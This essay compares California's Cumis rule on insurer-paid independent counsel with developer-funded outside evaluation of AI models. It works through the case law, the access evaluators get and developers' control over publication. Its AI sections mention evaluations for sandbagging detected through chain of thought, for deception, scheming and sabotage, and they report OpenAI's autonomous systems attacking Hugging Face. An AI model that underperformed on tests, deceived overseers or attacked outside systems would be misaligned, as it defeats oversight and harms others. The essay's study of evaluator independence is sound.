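# Paying for independent AI evaluators: what the Cumis rule on insurer-funded lawyers can and cannot supply

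## Background: when one party pays for another's independent expert

In California, an insurer that pays for a customer's legal defence while keeping the right to refuse coverage later may have to pay for a lawyer whom the customer chooses. Lawyers call this the Cumis rule, after the insurance company that lost the 1984 case behind it. AI developers are in a position that looks similar when they bring in outside organisations, known as evaluators, to test a model for dangerous abilities or check the company's safety claims. Developers often pay for the work, and they keep powers over it, such as approving what the evaluator publishes. In both settings, someone with a stake in the result pays for an expert who is supposed to judge independently. Courts have had four decades to work out the insurance version, while most of the AI arrangements are a few years old and the most ambitious date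 from autumn 2026.

### Defending a lawsuit and paying for it

A liability policy protects its holder (the insured) against lawsuits. In *Buss v. Superior Court* (1997), the California Supreme Court described an insurance policy as a contract in which the insured pays premiums and the insurer makes promises in return. A standard business liability policy contains two main promises: the duty to indemnify, which requires the insurer to pay a judgment or settlement that the policy covers, and the duty to defend, which requires it to provide and pay for a lawyer when somebody sues the insured. Lawsuits cost money even for people who win them, and the court remarked that the defence may matter as much to the insured as the indemnity.

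An insurer's duty to defend begins earlier and covers more claims than its duty to indemnify. The insurer owes indemnity only after the insured's liability is established, and only for claims that the policy covers on the facts proved. It owes a defence from the moment the insured hands over the lawsuit, for any claim that the policy might cover on the facts alleged or otherwise known. The duty to defend lasts until the lawsuit ends or the insurer shows that the policy cannot cover any of the claims. Showing this does not undo the duty the insurer had before then.

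Suppose a guest falls down the front steps at a party after colliding with the host. The guest sues, alleging that the host shoved him on purpose, but the host says he tripped. The host's insurance policy covers injuries he causes through carelessness but not those he causes on purpose. If the jury clears him, nobody owes damages. If it finds him negligent, the insurer pays. If it finds that he shoved the guest on purpose, he pays himself. The insurer may well believe the guest, and so expect to owe nothing, but it cannot know until the case is over.

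Why not refuse to defend and wait to see? The California Supreme Court's answer, in *Gray v. Zurich Insurance Co* (1966), was that this gets things backwards. Vernon Gray, a doctor, had struck another driver after their cars nearly collided, and the driver sued him for wilful assault. Zurich, Gray's insurer, declined to defend him because his policy excluded intentional injury. Gray argued self-defence at his own expense, lost, and owed $6,000. The court held that Zurich should have defended him. Whether the policy covered the loss depended on the outcome of the very lawsuit that Zurich had stayed out of, and even after the verdict nobody could be sure whether the jury had found negligent or intentional conduct. People who sue also tend to draft their complaints in the broadest terms, and they can amend an allegation of intent into one of carelessness later. (This was the court's secondary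 ground. Its main one was that the exclusion was unclear and sat in fine print. But the idea that *potential* coverage is enough to require a defence is the part that *Buss* carried forward.)

Refusing to defend can also be expensive. When the court sent Gray's case back for an assessment of damages, it included the $6,000 judgment as well as the legal costs. Zurich had argued that it owed only the costs, because nobody had shown that the policy covered the judgment, but the court rejected this argument. An insurer that wrongly refuses to defend may therefore have to pay for a loss it could have contested had it defended.

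The insurer usually responds with a reservation of rights, a notice that it will defend now but may deny coverage later. In *San Diego Federal Credit Union v. Cumis Ins. Society, Inc.* (1984), the California Court of Appeal called this the standard practice when some of the allegations fall outside the policy. The insured still gets a lawyer, and the coverage dispute is postponed.

It also puts the lawyer in a difficult position. The host and his insurer both want the jury to clear him, but if he is going to lose, he needs a finding of carelessness, while the insurer would do better with a finding of intent. Zurich raised this problem in its own defence in *Gray*, but the court thought a reservation of rights solved it. Because the injured person's lawsuit does not decide coverage, the insurer can dispute coverage afterwards and share the insured's interests until then. The Court of Appeal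 in *Cumis* was more concerned about the pressure on a lawyer whom the insurer selects, and held that the insurer must pay for independent counsel in that situation.

Independent counsel can cost an insurer a lot. H & H Sports, which had supplied advertising services to Los Angeles Lakers owner Jerry Buss, sued him on 27 claims. His insurer, Transamerica, maintained that its policies potentially covered only one of them, for defamation. It nevertheless defended the whole suit under a reservation of rights and, because of the resulting conflict, paid a little over $1 million to independent counsel. Transamerica's own expert later put the cost of defending the defamation claim at less than $56,000. Buss settled for $8.5 million, and Transamerica refused to contribute.

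### What an outside evaluation of an AI model involves

An outside evaluation produces evidence about a model or about its developer's claims. OpenAI describes how it sets one up in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). The company gives the evaluator secure access to a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model from some stage of its training. If the test calls for it, the company also provides a version with fewer safeguards, so that refusals don't hide what the model can do. The evaluator then applies its own methods. For GPT-5, outside teams examined long stretches of autonomous work, deception of human overseers, the planning of laboratory experiments and offensive hacking. Some could check the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, for signs that it was deliberately underperforming because it had detected a test.

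Elicitation is the work of drawing out what a model can do, and a weak effort can make a capable model look harmless.

Some evaluators review a developer's work without running tests of their own. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model anyone can download and modify, OpenAI trained a version of it to be as dangerous as possible, to estimate what a malicious user might achieve. Few organisations outside the major developers could repeat this experiment, so OpenAI asked outsiders to review its methods instead. It changed the procedure in response and published its reasons for rejecting the recommendations it did not adopt. METR (2026), a nonprofit evaluator, reviewed a developer's written argument, the section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on AI systems automating research and development. It then published an updated review that anticipated changes to Anthropic's text.

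Developers also bring in outsiders because they lack the staff or the specialist knowledge. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most advanced models, lists this as a reason to use them, along with confirming the developer's work and testing its claims by different methods. The reason matters for independence, because a biologist who designs a test for a short-handed safety team has a different job from one who checks that team's conclusions, although the developer may pay both.

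Until recently, evaluators often saw only the final checkpoint, shortly before public release. Apollo Research, which evaluates whether models pursue hidden aims, argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this is too late. Some of the failures it worries about could happen while a company is using a model internally, long before customers have it. Many risks also depend on the procedures and monitoring around a model, which testing the model alone does not cover.

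In September 2026, after OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI's chief executive promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. Anthropic made a similar commitment, and by mid-October, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a METR team had started work on those terms. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with four organisations. In one, described in Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will spend four months inside OpenAI studying models during training, testing and internal use. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes another pilot, a narrower six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests, which look for behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

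Some researchers think "employee-like" overstates the evaluators' access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quoted Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who objected that none of the evaluators could see OpenAI's internal messages and that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees. OpenAI answered that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

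### System cards and audits

Most readers learn about an outside evaluation from a system card, which a developer publishes with a new model to describe its abilities, its safeguards and the tests behind the company's conclusions. Apollo's *Scheming research* page, for instance, lists the July 2026 card for OpenAI's GPT-5.6, for which Apollo assessed strategic deception, scheming and sabotage. The developer writes the card, so it decides how much of the evaluator's work to include. In a Future of Life Institute survey (2025), OpenAI said it reports outside findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant". Some evaluators publish fuller accounts of their own, and METR is to publish the results of its risk assessments at Anthropic.

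An audit covers more than an evaluation does. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses the word for third-party assessment of a company's safety and security practices. An evaluator might find that a model can help someone write malicious software. An auditor would check whether the company has a procedure for handling such a finding, and whether anybody follows it. In practice the two overlap. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, several developers shared their most capable internal models and private information about how they use and monitor AI. METR assessed the companies as well as the models, and designed the exercise to be repeated periodically instead of tying it to product releases.

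The difference has begun to matter in law. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) surveys the American statutes. Illinois will require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028. California has created an official designation for organisations that verify AI systems, but does not require developers to hire one. Outside evaluation therefore still happens mostly when a developer agrees to it or commissions it, and Kalkar and colleagues point out that the developer controls the terms either way.

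### The two arrangements side by side

Developers know that paying for scrutiny looks bad. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors in cash or model credits, though some decline, and it says that payment never depends on the results. Anthropic wants evaluators to hold no equity in the company they assess. These precautions address evaluators' motives, but developers also have some control over what evaluators publish. OpenAI's agreements require its written approval before publication, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that Anthropic can require redactions of certain sensitive findings.

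| | Insurer-funded defence | Outside AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Payer | The insurer | Usually the developer, though some evaluators decline payment |
| Expert | A defence lawyer | An evaluator |
| Person protected | The insured | Open question |
| Power the payer keeps | To deny coverage after defending the case | To approve publication or require redactions, among others |

We found no published work that compares insurer-funded lawyers with developer-funded AI evaluators, so the analogy itself needs testing.

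The open cell is the most obvious place where the comparison might fail. An insured who gets a compromised lawyer is an identifiable person who has a contract and has paid premiums for the defence. The evaluator's only contract may be with the developer, whose product and claims are being examined. The people with most to lose from a bad evaluation may be its relying parties: the users, regulators, insurers and members of the public who depend on it but did not commission it. Kalkar and colleagues warn against confusing the company under evaluation with the people whose decisions the evidence should support. Insurance law seldom faces that confusion, because the rule protects the same person the lawyer defends.

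Someone drafting an evaluation agreement might want to borrow two parts of the Cumis rule. The first is its trigger, the event that turns a possible conflict of interest into an enforceable entitlement. For an insured, a reservation of rights can be that event. Could a developer's reserved power over an evaluation also serve as a trigger? The second is the funding rule, which makes the insurer pay for a lawyer it did not choose. Could a similar rule make a developer pay for an evaluator someone else selects?

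## When a reservation of rights entitles the insured to independent counsel

The *Cumis* case began when Magdaline Eisenmann sued the San Diego Navy Federal Credit Union and two individuals for wrongful discharge, breach of contract and intentional infliction of emotional distress, among other things. According to the California Court of Appeal's 1984 opinion, she sought $750,000 in general damages and $6.5 million in punitive damages, which punish the defendant rather than compensate the victim. The credit union passed the lawsuit to its insurer, Cumis Insurance Society. Willis McAllister, a lawyer for Cumis, read the complaint and concluded that Cumis had to defend the suit.

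McAllister hired a San Diego law firm, Goebel & Monaghan, to defend the insureds against every claim. He also wrote to the insureds that Cumis reserved the right to deny coverage later, because he believed that their policies would not pay if the jury found wilful conduct and might not pay for a breach of contract. Cumis denied coverage for punitive damages at once, and it reserved the right to recover from the insureds any settlement it paid that the policies turned out not to cover. McAllister never asked Goebel & Monaghan for an opinion on coverage, and the firm gave none to Cumis or the insureds.

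The credit union hired a second firm, Saxon, Alt & Brewer, to protect its own interests, and asked Cumis to pay. McAllister at first accepted that California law required Cumis to pay, and it paid two invoices. When more arrived, he consulted the head office and asked Goebel & Monaghan whether it had a conflict of interest. The firm, which had a stake in the answer, saw none. The head office agreed, and Cumis stopped paying.

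By then, Eisenmann had demanded an amount within the policy limits at a settlement conference. Cumis authorised only a lower offer, and the case did not settle. Goebel & Monaghan had been in touch with Cumis before and during the conference, but told the credit union about the conference only afterwards. The credit union wrote to the firm to object. Cumis would pay if the case settled, but if a jury awarded a larger sum for wilful conduct, the credit union might have to pay all of it. Going to trial could therefore save Cumis money while adding to the credit union's risk.

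The trial court ordered Cumis to pay for the second firm. It reasoned that insurers give most of their work to a small number of lawyers, so a lawyer who neglects the insurer's interests might soon have no work, while he will probably never work for the insured again. The court concluded that he would be tempted to develop the facts in favour of the insurer, "his real client".

### Why one lawyer could not serve both sides

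The Court of Appeal upheld the order, but it put less weight on temptation than the trial court had and more on the lawyer's professional duties. Goebel & Monaghan had two clients, the insurer and the insured. Like the party host and his insurer, both wanted to win, but if they had to lose, they preferred different grounds. Even honest lawyers could not follow conflicting instructions from the two.

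The court gave several examples of decisions that would force the firm to choose between its clients. One was whether to ask for a special verdict, in which the jury answers specific questions instead of just deciding who won. A finding that the insureds had acted wilfully would help Cumis deny coverage, and the opposite finding would help the insureds claim it. Another was whether to recommend a settlement. The firm also had to investigate every possible basis for liability, and might learn things from the insureds that affected coverage. Clients who share a lawyer ordinarily have no secrets from each other on matters of common interest. Suppose the host from the party tells his lawyer that he was furious with the guest all evening. Telling the insurer would hurt the host, and withholding it would hurt the insurer.

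The insurer, Cumis, relied on *Gray v. Zurich*, in which the California Supreme Court had dismissed the same worry about a conflict of interest because the injured person's lawsuit does not decide coverage. The trial court said this reasoning "just does not stand scrutiny", since the lawyer in that lawsuit develops the facts that the coverage dispute will later depend on. The Court of Appeal held that *Gray* established an insurer's duty to defend despite a conflict, but did not decide whether that duty includes paying for the insured's own lawyer.

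Most of the ideas in *Cumis*, including the insurer's duty to pay, came from earlier cases. In *Tomerlin v. Canadian Indemnity Co.* (1964), the Supreme Court held that an insurer whose interests conflict with the insured's cannot make the insured give up control of the defence. *Executive Aviation v. National Insurance Underwriters* (1971) also required the insurer to pay the reasonable cost of a lawyer the insured selected. In that case, however, the same lawyer was defending the insured in one lawsuit and opposing it on coverage in another, which Goebel & Monaghan had not done. The Court of Appeal in *Cumis* considered the two conflicts equally real, differing "only in degree of immediacy", and so extended the right to payment to an insured who had only received a reservation of rights.

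Cumis argued that any conflict was still only potential, because nobody yet knew whether the jury would receive a special verdict form or consider punitive damages. The court called the distinction between potential and actual conflicts unworkable, because often nobody will know until shortly before the jury retires, when it is too late for a new lawyer to take over the case or repair the damage. The court wanted the parties to identify the conflict early, and held that a lawyer hired by the insurer must explain it to both clients. Unless the insured gives informed consent, the insurer must pay the reasonable cost of independent counsel.

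### The insurers' objections

Insurers disliked the decision, mostly because of what it cost them. *Calif. Must Clarify Independent Counsel Rates For Insurers* (Haskett, Buschell and Lanosa, 2020) traces the statute that followed to these complaints. The California Legislature both wrote the Cumis rule into law and limited it, in a statute that took effect in January 1988.

In *United States Fid. & Guar. Co. v. Superior Court* (1988), USF&G asked the courts to abolish the Cumis rule. It was one of several insurers funding the defence of a property company and people connected with it against roughly 30 lawsuits over oil and gas investments. The independent lawyer, Marc Kent, had billed almost $1.6 million by November 1987. USF&G alleged that this was well over twice the amount in dispute, and that the bills included orchids, limousines and about $32,000 for preparing the bills. The court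 stressed that most of these allegations had not yet been proved. It also had Kent's first report to the insurers, which described three lawsuits that each sought more than $82 million.

USF&G argued that *Cumis* contradicted *Gray*, and that a Court of Appeal cannot overrule the Supreme Court. The judges answered that the passage in *Gray* was not necessary to its result, so it did not bind them. The passage also addressed the insurer's conflict but not the lawyer's. An insurer may protect its own interests in a coverage dispute, but a lawyer with two clients has duties to both. The judges accepted that "reasonable minds may differ" about the premise of *Cumis*, but found no flaw serious enough to justify abandoning it. They added that later courts had already narrowed the rule and that the Legislature had just enacted a refined version.

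This last point was probably the strongest. Whether or not the court read *Gray* correctly, the right to independent counsel no longer depended on a single appellate decision.

Another objection is that the rule insults the lawyers insurers hire. The court in *Dynamic Concepts, Inc. v. Truck Insurance Exchange* (1998) had some sympathy with this. It found no reason to presume that appointed lawyers would neglect the insured or act as "coverage spies", because a lawyer who did so would risk a malpractice suit and professional discipline, and the insurer might lose its right to contest coverage. In the court's view, the Legislature had rejected the "absolutist" assumption that appointed lawyers always steer cases to the insurer's advantage.

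The *Cumis* court would answer that even an honest lawyer cannot fulfill inconsistent duties. Each position seems right to me for some cases. An honest lawyer can serve both the insurer and the insured when nothing the lawyer does can affect coverage, but has to disappoint one of them when the lawyer's ordinary decisions will affect it. The statute is meant to distinguish these two kinds of cases.

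### The statutory trigger

Subdivision (a) of section 2860 of the California Civil Code contains the basic duty. When an insurer owes a defence and a conflict of interest arises that requires independent counsel, the insurer must provide it unless the insured waives the right in writing. This is somewhat circular, because it requires independent counsel when there is the sort of conflict that requires independent counsel. Subdivision (b) supplies the content:

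- A conflict may exist when the insurer reserves its rights on an issue and the lawyer it first retained can control how that coverage issue comes out.
- No conflict exists over allegations or facts for which the insurer denies coverage.
- A claim for punitive damages does not create a conflict.
- Nor does a claim for more than the policy limits, taken alone.

The first of these can be called the control test. It depends on what the lawyer is able to do, so the insured does not have to show that the lawyer has already done it. But even when the lawyer can control the outcome, the wording is only that a conflict "may exist", and the *Dynamic Concepts* court pointed out that the statute does not clearly fix when the insured's right begins.

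The exclusion for outright denials makes sense up to a point, since an insurer that has denied coverage has left no reserved question for its lawyer to influence. But if an insurer accepts coverage for one claim and denies it for another, it would still rather the insured lose on the second than on the first. On its face, subdivision (b) gives the insured less protection against this conflict of interest when the insurer denies coverage than when it reserves its rights. The insured's main remedy is to sue the insurer for wrongly denying coverage.

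The exclusion for punitive damages removes one of the arguments that succeeded in 1984. In *Foremost Ins. Co. v. Wilks* (1988), the Court of Appeal likewise held that a request for punitive damages does not by itself entitle the insured to independent counsel. But the credit union would probably still win today, because Cumis also reserved its rights over wilful conduct, and the trial evidence would have borne directly on whether the conduct was wilful.

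An insured can waive the right by signing a statement provided in subdivision (e). In it, the insured confirms that it has been told of the right and has considered the matter fully, freely waives the right "at this time", and authorises the insurer to select a lawyer. The waiver must be express and in writing, so cooperating with the insurer's lawyer does not by itself meet the statute's description of a waiver.

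### A reservation that passes the control test and one that fails

The party host's insurer defends him but reserves the right to deny coverage if he shoved the guest on purpose. The trial will be about whether he did. His lawyer decides which witnesses to call, how strongly to argue that he tripped, and whether to ask the jury for a separate finding on intent. All of these decisions affect whether the insurer pays, so the reservation entitles him to independent counsel.

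Some reservations would not entitle the host to independent counsel. Say the policy excludes injuries to relatives who live in the host's household, and the insurer thinks the guest is a cousin who has moved into the spare room. Whether that is true might decide coverage by itself, but the jury has no reason to consider where the guest lives. The lawyer can defend the host as well as possible without affecting the answer, and the insurer can dispute that point separately.

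The second example is close to *McGee v. Superior Court* (1985), where a car owner was hurt as a passenger while somebody else drove. The insurer reserved its rights under an exclusion for resident relatives, and the court held that this had nothing to do with whether the driver was liable for the injuries. The court also reinterpreted *Cumis*, saying the "crucial fact" there was that coverage depended on the insured's own conduct, which the parties would dispute at trial. Later courts adopted this reading.

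Courts often cite *Executive Aviation* as a case in which the insured was entitled to independent counsel. A plane crashed on a demonstration flight for potential buyers, killing everyone aboard, and the passengers' heirs sued. The insurance did not cover commercial passenger flights. Classifying the flight as commercial would also make it easier for the heirs to win, because the law holds commercial carriers to a higher standard of care. Whatever position the defence lawyer took on the nature of the flight, he would be working against either the insurer or the insured. In *James 3 Corp. v. Truck Ins. Exchange* (2001), the Court of Appeal quoted a description of this conflict as the paradigm case for independent counsel.

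### How the courts narrowed the trigger

Even before the statute took effect, the Court of Appeal had begun to retreat from the idea that every reservation of rights creates a conflict. In *Native Sun Inv. Grp. v. Ticor Title Ins* (1987), the State of California claimed that it owned some of the coastal land an investment group had bought, and that the public had acquired rights in the land through long use. Ticor, the group's title insurer, accepted coverage for the ownership claim but not for the public-use claim. The court held that the group was not entitled to independent counsel, because whether the policy covered public-use rights depended on the policy's wording, and nothing in the dispute with the state would help to settle that question.

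The court then noticed that Ticor's lawyer might still have steered the case so that the group lost on the uncovered claim instead of the covered one. It declined to extend *Cumis* to this risk because the trial judge had found that Ticor let the lawyer run the case as he saw fit and that he never put Ticor's interests first. I find this part less convincing. The *Cumis* court had wanted to settle the matter before any harm occurred, and an insured deciding at the start whether to trust the lawyer cannot rely on a finding made after the lawsuit is over.

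Insurers often quote the requirement in *Dynamic Concepts* that the conflict be "significant, not merely theoretical, actual, not merely potential". A German distributor had sued a software company over a terminated agreement and for libel, and only the libel claim was potentially covered. Truck Insurance Exchange agreed to defend the whole lawsuit under a reservation of rights and let the company's own lawyer, Ernest Chen, keep control of the case. Chen maintained that any reservation automatically entitled his client to independent counsel at Truck's expense. He refused to explain what the conflict was, sued Truck, and secretly settled the distributor's lawsuit.

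The court compared this haste to a farmer pulling up his crops each night to see how they were growing. It held that a reservation does not automatically create the right, and that an insurer may take a reasonable time to work out whether there is a conflict. (Truck still ended up owing $20,000 for independent counsel under the trial court's judgment, which it chose not to contest unless the company won its appeal.)

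Whether there is an actual conflict can depend on which rights the insurer reserves. The policy in this case excluded statements that the insured knew to be false. If Truck had reserved its rights on that exclusion, it would have had a stake in what the company knew when it made the allegedly libellous statements, and the lawyer defending the libel claim could well have influenced the evidence. But Truck never mentioned the exclusion before the settlement, so the court found no actual conflict.

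*James 3* added that the reserved issue must concern coverage and must be one the parties will litigate in the lawsuit against the insured. Coca-Cola had sued a maker of Slurpee syrup, alleging that it dispensed generic syrup through Coca-Cola's machines. Truck, again the insurer, reserved the right to recover the cost of defending claims outside the policy. The syrup maker argued that the defense lawyer controls his own timesheets, and so controls how much of the cost falls on each claim. The court replied that dividing the bill is not a coverage question and that nobody would litigate it in Coca-Cola's lawsuit.

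According to the same opinion, an insured who does not meet the control test may still be entitled to independent counsel if the insurer covers both sides of the lawsuit, is suing the insured, or pursues a settlement above the policy limits without the insured's consent and leaves the insured exposed to other claims. More generally, the right can arise whenever a lawyer serves one client less effectively because of his duties to the other.

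The argument over "actual" and "potential" conflicts came up again in *Centex Homes v. St. Paul Fire & Marine Ins. Co.* (2018). Homeowners had sued Centex over construction defects. St. Paul, which insured one of the subcontractors, defended Centex but reserved the right not to pay for damage that other subcontractors had caused. Centex argued that any possible conflict should entitle it to independent counsel, because subdivision (a) mentions a "possible conflict".

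The court disagreed. The phrase appears in the part of the statute about waiver, and it means an insured can give up the right before or after a conflict becomes real. The right itself arises only when there is a conflict. The court also cited *Gafcon v. Ponsor & Associates* (2002), where the test was whether the reason for the reservation would lead someone to assert theories that undermine the insured's defence.

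Centex then tried to meet the control test. Coverage depended partly on whose work had caused the damage, and Centex argued that the lawyer could influence how that question was decided. But Centex was strictly liable to the homeowners, meaning it had to pay for defects whoever was at fault, so their lawsuit would not necessarily settle whose work had caused the damage. Centex also produced no usable evidence that the lawyer could affect the question. As the trial court had said, there was clearly a conflict between St. Paul and Centex, but it did not extend to the lawyer. Because Centex lost largely for lack of evidence, the case does not rule out a different result where the cause of the damage is actually disputed at trial.

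Lawyers for policyholders think the courts have gone wrong here. Plaintiff Magazine's *Debunking the Cumis counsel myths* calls the language about actual conflicts "sloppy" and argues that a potential conflict is enough. It contends that, in practice, insurers who demand an actual conflict are demanding proof that their lawyer has already harmed the insured. This is a fair complaint about the second half of *Native Sun* but a weaker one about the statute, because the control test concerns what a lawyer can do. The *Centex* court remarked that its case did not depend on "the abstraction" of actual versus potential conflicts. An insured still needs a specific account of how the lawyer's decisions could change the answer to the reserved question.

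Commentators disagree about how much section 2860 changed the Cumis rule. Brown and Romaker's *Cumis, Conflicts and the Civil Code* is subtitled "Section 2860 Changes Little". Claims Journal's *The Insurer's Duty to Provide Independent Counsel in California* (2013) describes a bigger change, from a rule that a potential conflict could trigger to one that requires a conflict to have arisen. The later decisions fit the second view better, although *McGee* and *Native Sun* had begun to narrow the rule before the statute took effect.

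Under the statute, a reservation letter is usually necessary to entitle the insured to independent counsel, but it is not sufficient. One also has to compare the reserved issue with the issues in the lawsuit and ask whether the lawyer's work on one could decide the other. Wikipedia's *Cumis counsel* describes the letter as producing an actual conflict, which gave the insured an enforceable right to independent counsel. This common summary reasonably describes what the court decided in 1984, but it is out of date.

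### Why insurers reserve their rights anyway

An insurer that reserves its rights may have to pay for a lawyer it did not choose, but one that defends without a reservation may lose the right to deny coverage. Under the usual statement of this rule, which appears in *Miller v. Elite Insurance Co.* (1980), a liability insurer that knows of a reason to deny coverage but takes over the defence without reserving its rights cannot rely on that reason later. The Court of Appeal quoted the rule in *Melton v. Industrial Indemnity Co.* (2001) and again in *Dollinger DeAnza* (2011), both excerpted by the legal research service Alexi.

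The loss of rights is not automatic in California, where the rule combines two doctrines, waiver and estoppel. Waiver means deliberately giving up a known right. In *Waller v. Truck Insurance Exchange* (1995), the California Supreme Court held that the insured must prove waiver by clear and convincing evidence, and that courts should decide doubtful cases against waiver. Estoppel protects someone who relied on another's conduct and was harmed as a result. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, read *Waller* as requiring an insured to show either misconduct by the insurer or harmful reliance.

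In *Waller*, an insurer gave one reason for refusing to defend, and the insureds argued that it had waived all the others. The Supreme Court rejected that argument. An insured whose insurer defends him for two years without mentioning a coverage problem has a better case, because he may have turned down a settlement or decided not to hire his own lawyer. In *Tomerlin*, the insurer had induced the insured to withdraw his personal lawyer, and the court barred it from contesting coverage afterwards. So an insurer that forgets to send a reservation of rights letter does not always lose its rights, but it gives the insured an argument that the letter would have prevented.

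An insurer can also withdraw a reservation of rights. When the syrup maker in *James 3* demanded independent counsel, Truck withdrew its reservations about advertising activities and breach of contract, and so agreed to pay compensatory damages on the trademark and unfair competition claims. The court saw no conflict in defending those claims, and Truck kept control of the defence. Because an insurer must pay for independent counsel when it keeps a reservation that creates a conflict, the Cumis rule gives it a reason to drop one it does not much need. However, JD Supra's *Cumis Counsel* warns that an insurer which waives a coverage defence to avoid paying for independent counsel may also be unable to use it against the injured person, if that person later sues the insurer to collect a judgment.

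## What the insurer must pay and how it can contest the bill

An insured who qualifies for independent counsel chooses the lawyer, but may have to pay part of the fee. Under section 2860(c) of the California Civil Code, the insurer can insist that the lawyer has at least five years of civil litigation practice, including substantial defence experience in the subject of the suit, and carries malpractice insurance. The insurer owes no more than the rates it actually pays the lawyers it ordinarily hires for similar cases in the community where the claim arose or is being defended.

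### Who pays the difference

Suppose the party host picks a lawyer who charges $500 an hour, while his insurer pays its regular lawyers $250 for similar injury cases nearby. If the defence takes 300 hours, the bill is $150,000. The insurer owes $75,000 and the host owes the other $75,000, unless his lawyer agrees to work for less. If he had accepted the insurer's lawyer, he would have paid nothing for his defence. A second insurer would not close the gap. Max Stern, an insurance lawyer, pointed out in a 2005 article available from Duane Morris that the lawyer cannot combine several insurers' contributions to reach a higher fee.

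The gap between the insurer's rate and the lawyer's can be small. In a case decided by the California Court of Appeal (2013), State Farm offered $150 an hour to a lawyer who wanted the $200 his client had been paying him. But White (2026) warns policyholders in *The Price of Independence* that insurers often offer $225 or $250 an hour, and that the shortfall in a major lawsuit can reach millions of dollars.

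The cap applies to the hourly rate, and the insurer can also object to the number of hours. In one dispute, State Farm refused to pay the last $59,000 billed by English & Gloven, the firm defending a policyholder named Behnke. According to a case summary by the law firm Horvitz & Levy, the arbitrator found that the firm had worked more hours than the case reasonably required. He awarded the firm $43,000. Meanwhile, Behnke had signed a $127,000 promissory note to his own lawyers, secured on his home, and they foreclosed. Behnke sued State Farm and lost.

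The capped rate is easy to work out when the insurer has defended hundreds of similar car accident cases in the same city. It is much harder to work out when the lawsuit is unusual, which is when people most want a specialist. The statute does not define "similar" or "community". Haskett and colleagues report that an insurer with no similar case asks the arbitrator to use the closest one it has, however different. They argue that the cap should not apply then, so that the insurer owes a reasonable rate, as it did under *Cumis*.

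White argues more broadly that insurers' regular lawyers often accept a discount on every case in return for steady work, so the discounted rate does not reflect the difficulty of any particular lawsuit. This is a good reason to ask the insurer which cases it is comparing, but a weaker one to ignore the discount, because the statute refers to the rates the insurer "actually" pays in the ordinary course of business, which for many insurers are the discounted rates.

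If the two sides can't agree and the policy has no procedure for fee disputes, they choose a single neutral arbitrator, whose decision is final and binding. Arbitration is cheaper than a trial, but it means courts rarely interpret the cap. Haskett and colleagues blame it for leaving the wording as unclear as it was in 1987. According to an account they cite, the wording came from a deal that trial lawyers and business groups made to avoid a fight over a ballot initiative and wrote down on a napkin.

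### When the insurer never hires a lawyer of its own

The control test refers to a lawyer "first retained by the insurer". In *Long v. Century Indemnity* (2008), the Court of Appeal decided whether the cap still applies if the insurer never retained one. California's toxic waste regulator had sued Harris, a recycling company, over a hazardous waste cleanup. Harris's insurer, INA, agreed to defend under a reservation of rights and asked Jay Long, who had represented Harris before, to take the case. Long wanted his normal rate, but INA offered only the capped one. He accepted it for the time being and reserved his right to claim the difference.

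Three years after the case settled, Long demanded the difference, then sued for more than $193,000. He argued that the cap was meant for cases where the insurer has picked a lawyer who might favour it, and that INA had never appointed one. The court disagreed, reasoning that the conflict comes from the opposed interests of the insurer and the insured, and exists whether or not the insurer hires a lawyer. INA could leave the whole defence to Long and still pay him the capped rate, and any dispute about the fee belonged in arbitration.

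The same reasoning protects insureds. An insurer cannot avoid paying for independent counsel by declining to hire a lawyer itself.

But the cap applies only when there is a conflict. In *County of San Bernardino v. Pacific Indemnity Co.* (1997), the insurer conceded that its reservation of rights created no such conflict, and the court held that section 2860 did not govern the lawyer's rate. Long objected that INA had denied any conflict while claiming a discount that requires one. His objection was fair, but it did not help him because he never alleged facts showing that there was no conflict.

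### Recovering money from the insured

An insurer that pays on time may still be able to get some of the money back. In *Buss*, the California Supreme Court held that when a lawsuit mixes claims the policy might cover with claims it could not possibly cover, the insurer has to defend all of them, because sorting them first would delay the defence. Afterwards, the insurer can ask the insured to repay the cost of defending the claims the policy could not have covered.

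The insurer must reserve this right but does not need the insured's consent. It must also prove, on the balance of probabilities, that each cost it wants back relates *solely* to claims outside the policy.

Suppose the guest who fell down the steps also sues the host over an unpaid loan. The host's lawyer spends 100 hours on the fall, 30 on the loan, and 20 questioning the guest about both. At $250 an hour, the insurer pays $37,500. It can later recover $7,500 for the hours spent on the loan, but nothing for the questioning, because the lawyer needed that work for the claim the policy might cover.

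So Transamerica could not subtract the cost of the defamation claim from the $1 million it had spent on Jerry Buss's defence and bill him for the rest. The California Supreme Court thought it "far from plain" that Transamerica could prove its case, and decided only that it should have the chance to try. The majority expected insurers to seek repayment only when the sums were clear and substantial and the insured could afford to repay them.

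Buss argued that the prospect of repayment would inhibit the defence. The majority saw no serious threat, since his lawyer remained free to conduct the case as he saw fit. It also thought that reimbursement would make insurers more willing to defend mixed lawsuits. Justice Kennard dissented because Transamerica had promised in its policies to defend any "suit", not just particular claims. In her view, insurers had chosen this wording to keep control of the whole lawsuit, and had agreed to pay for defending uncovered claims in exchange. That bargain is worth less to an insurer once independent counsel takes control, but Kennard observed that insurers had not rewritten their standard policies after *Cumis*.

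Policyholders' lawyers still object to the threat of repayment, which Stanzler, in *Reservations of rights undermine attorney-client trust*, calls a "sword of Damocles". According to Gordon Rees' *Insurer Reimbursement*, an insurer that reserved the right to repayment can seek all of its defence costs if it shows that there was never any potential for coverage.

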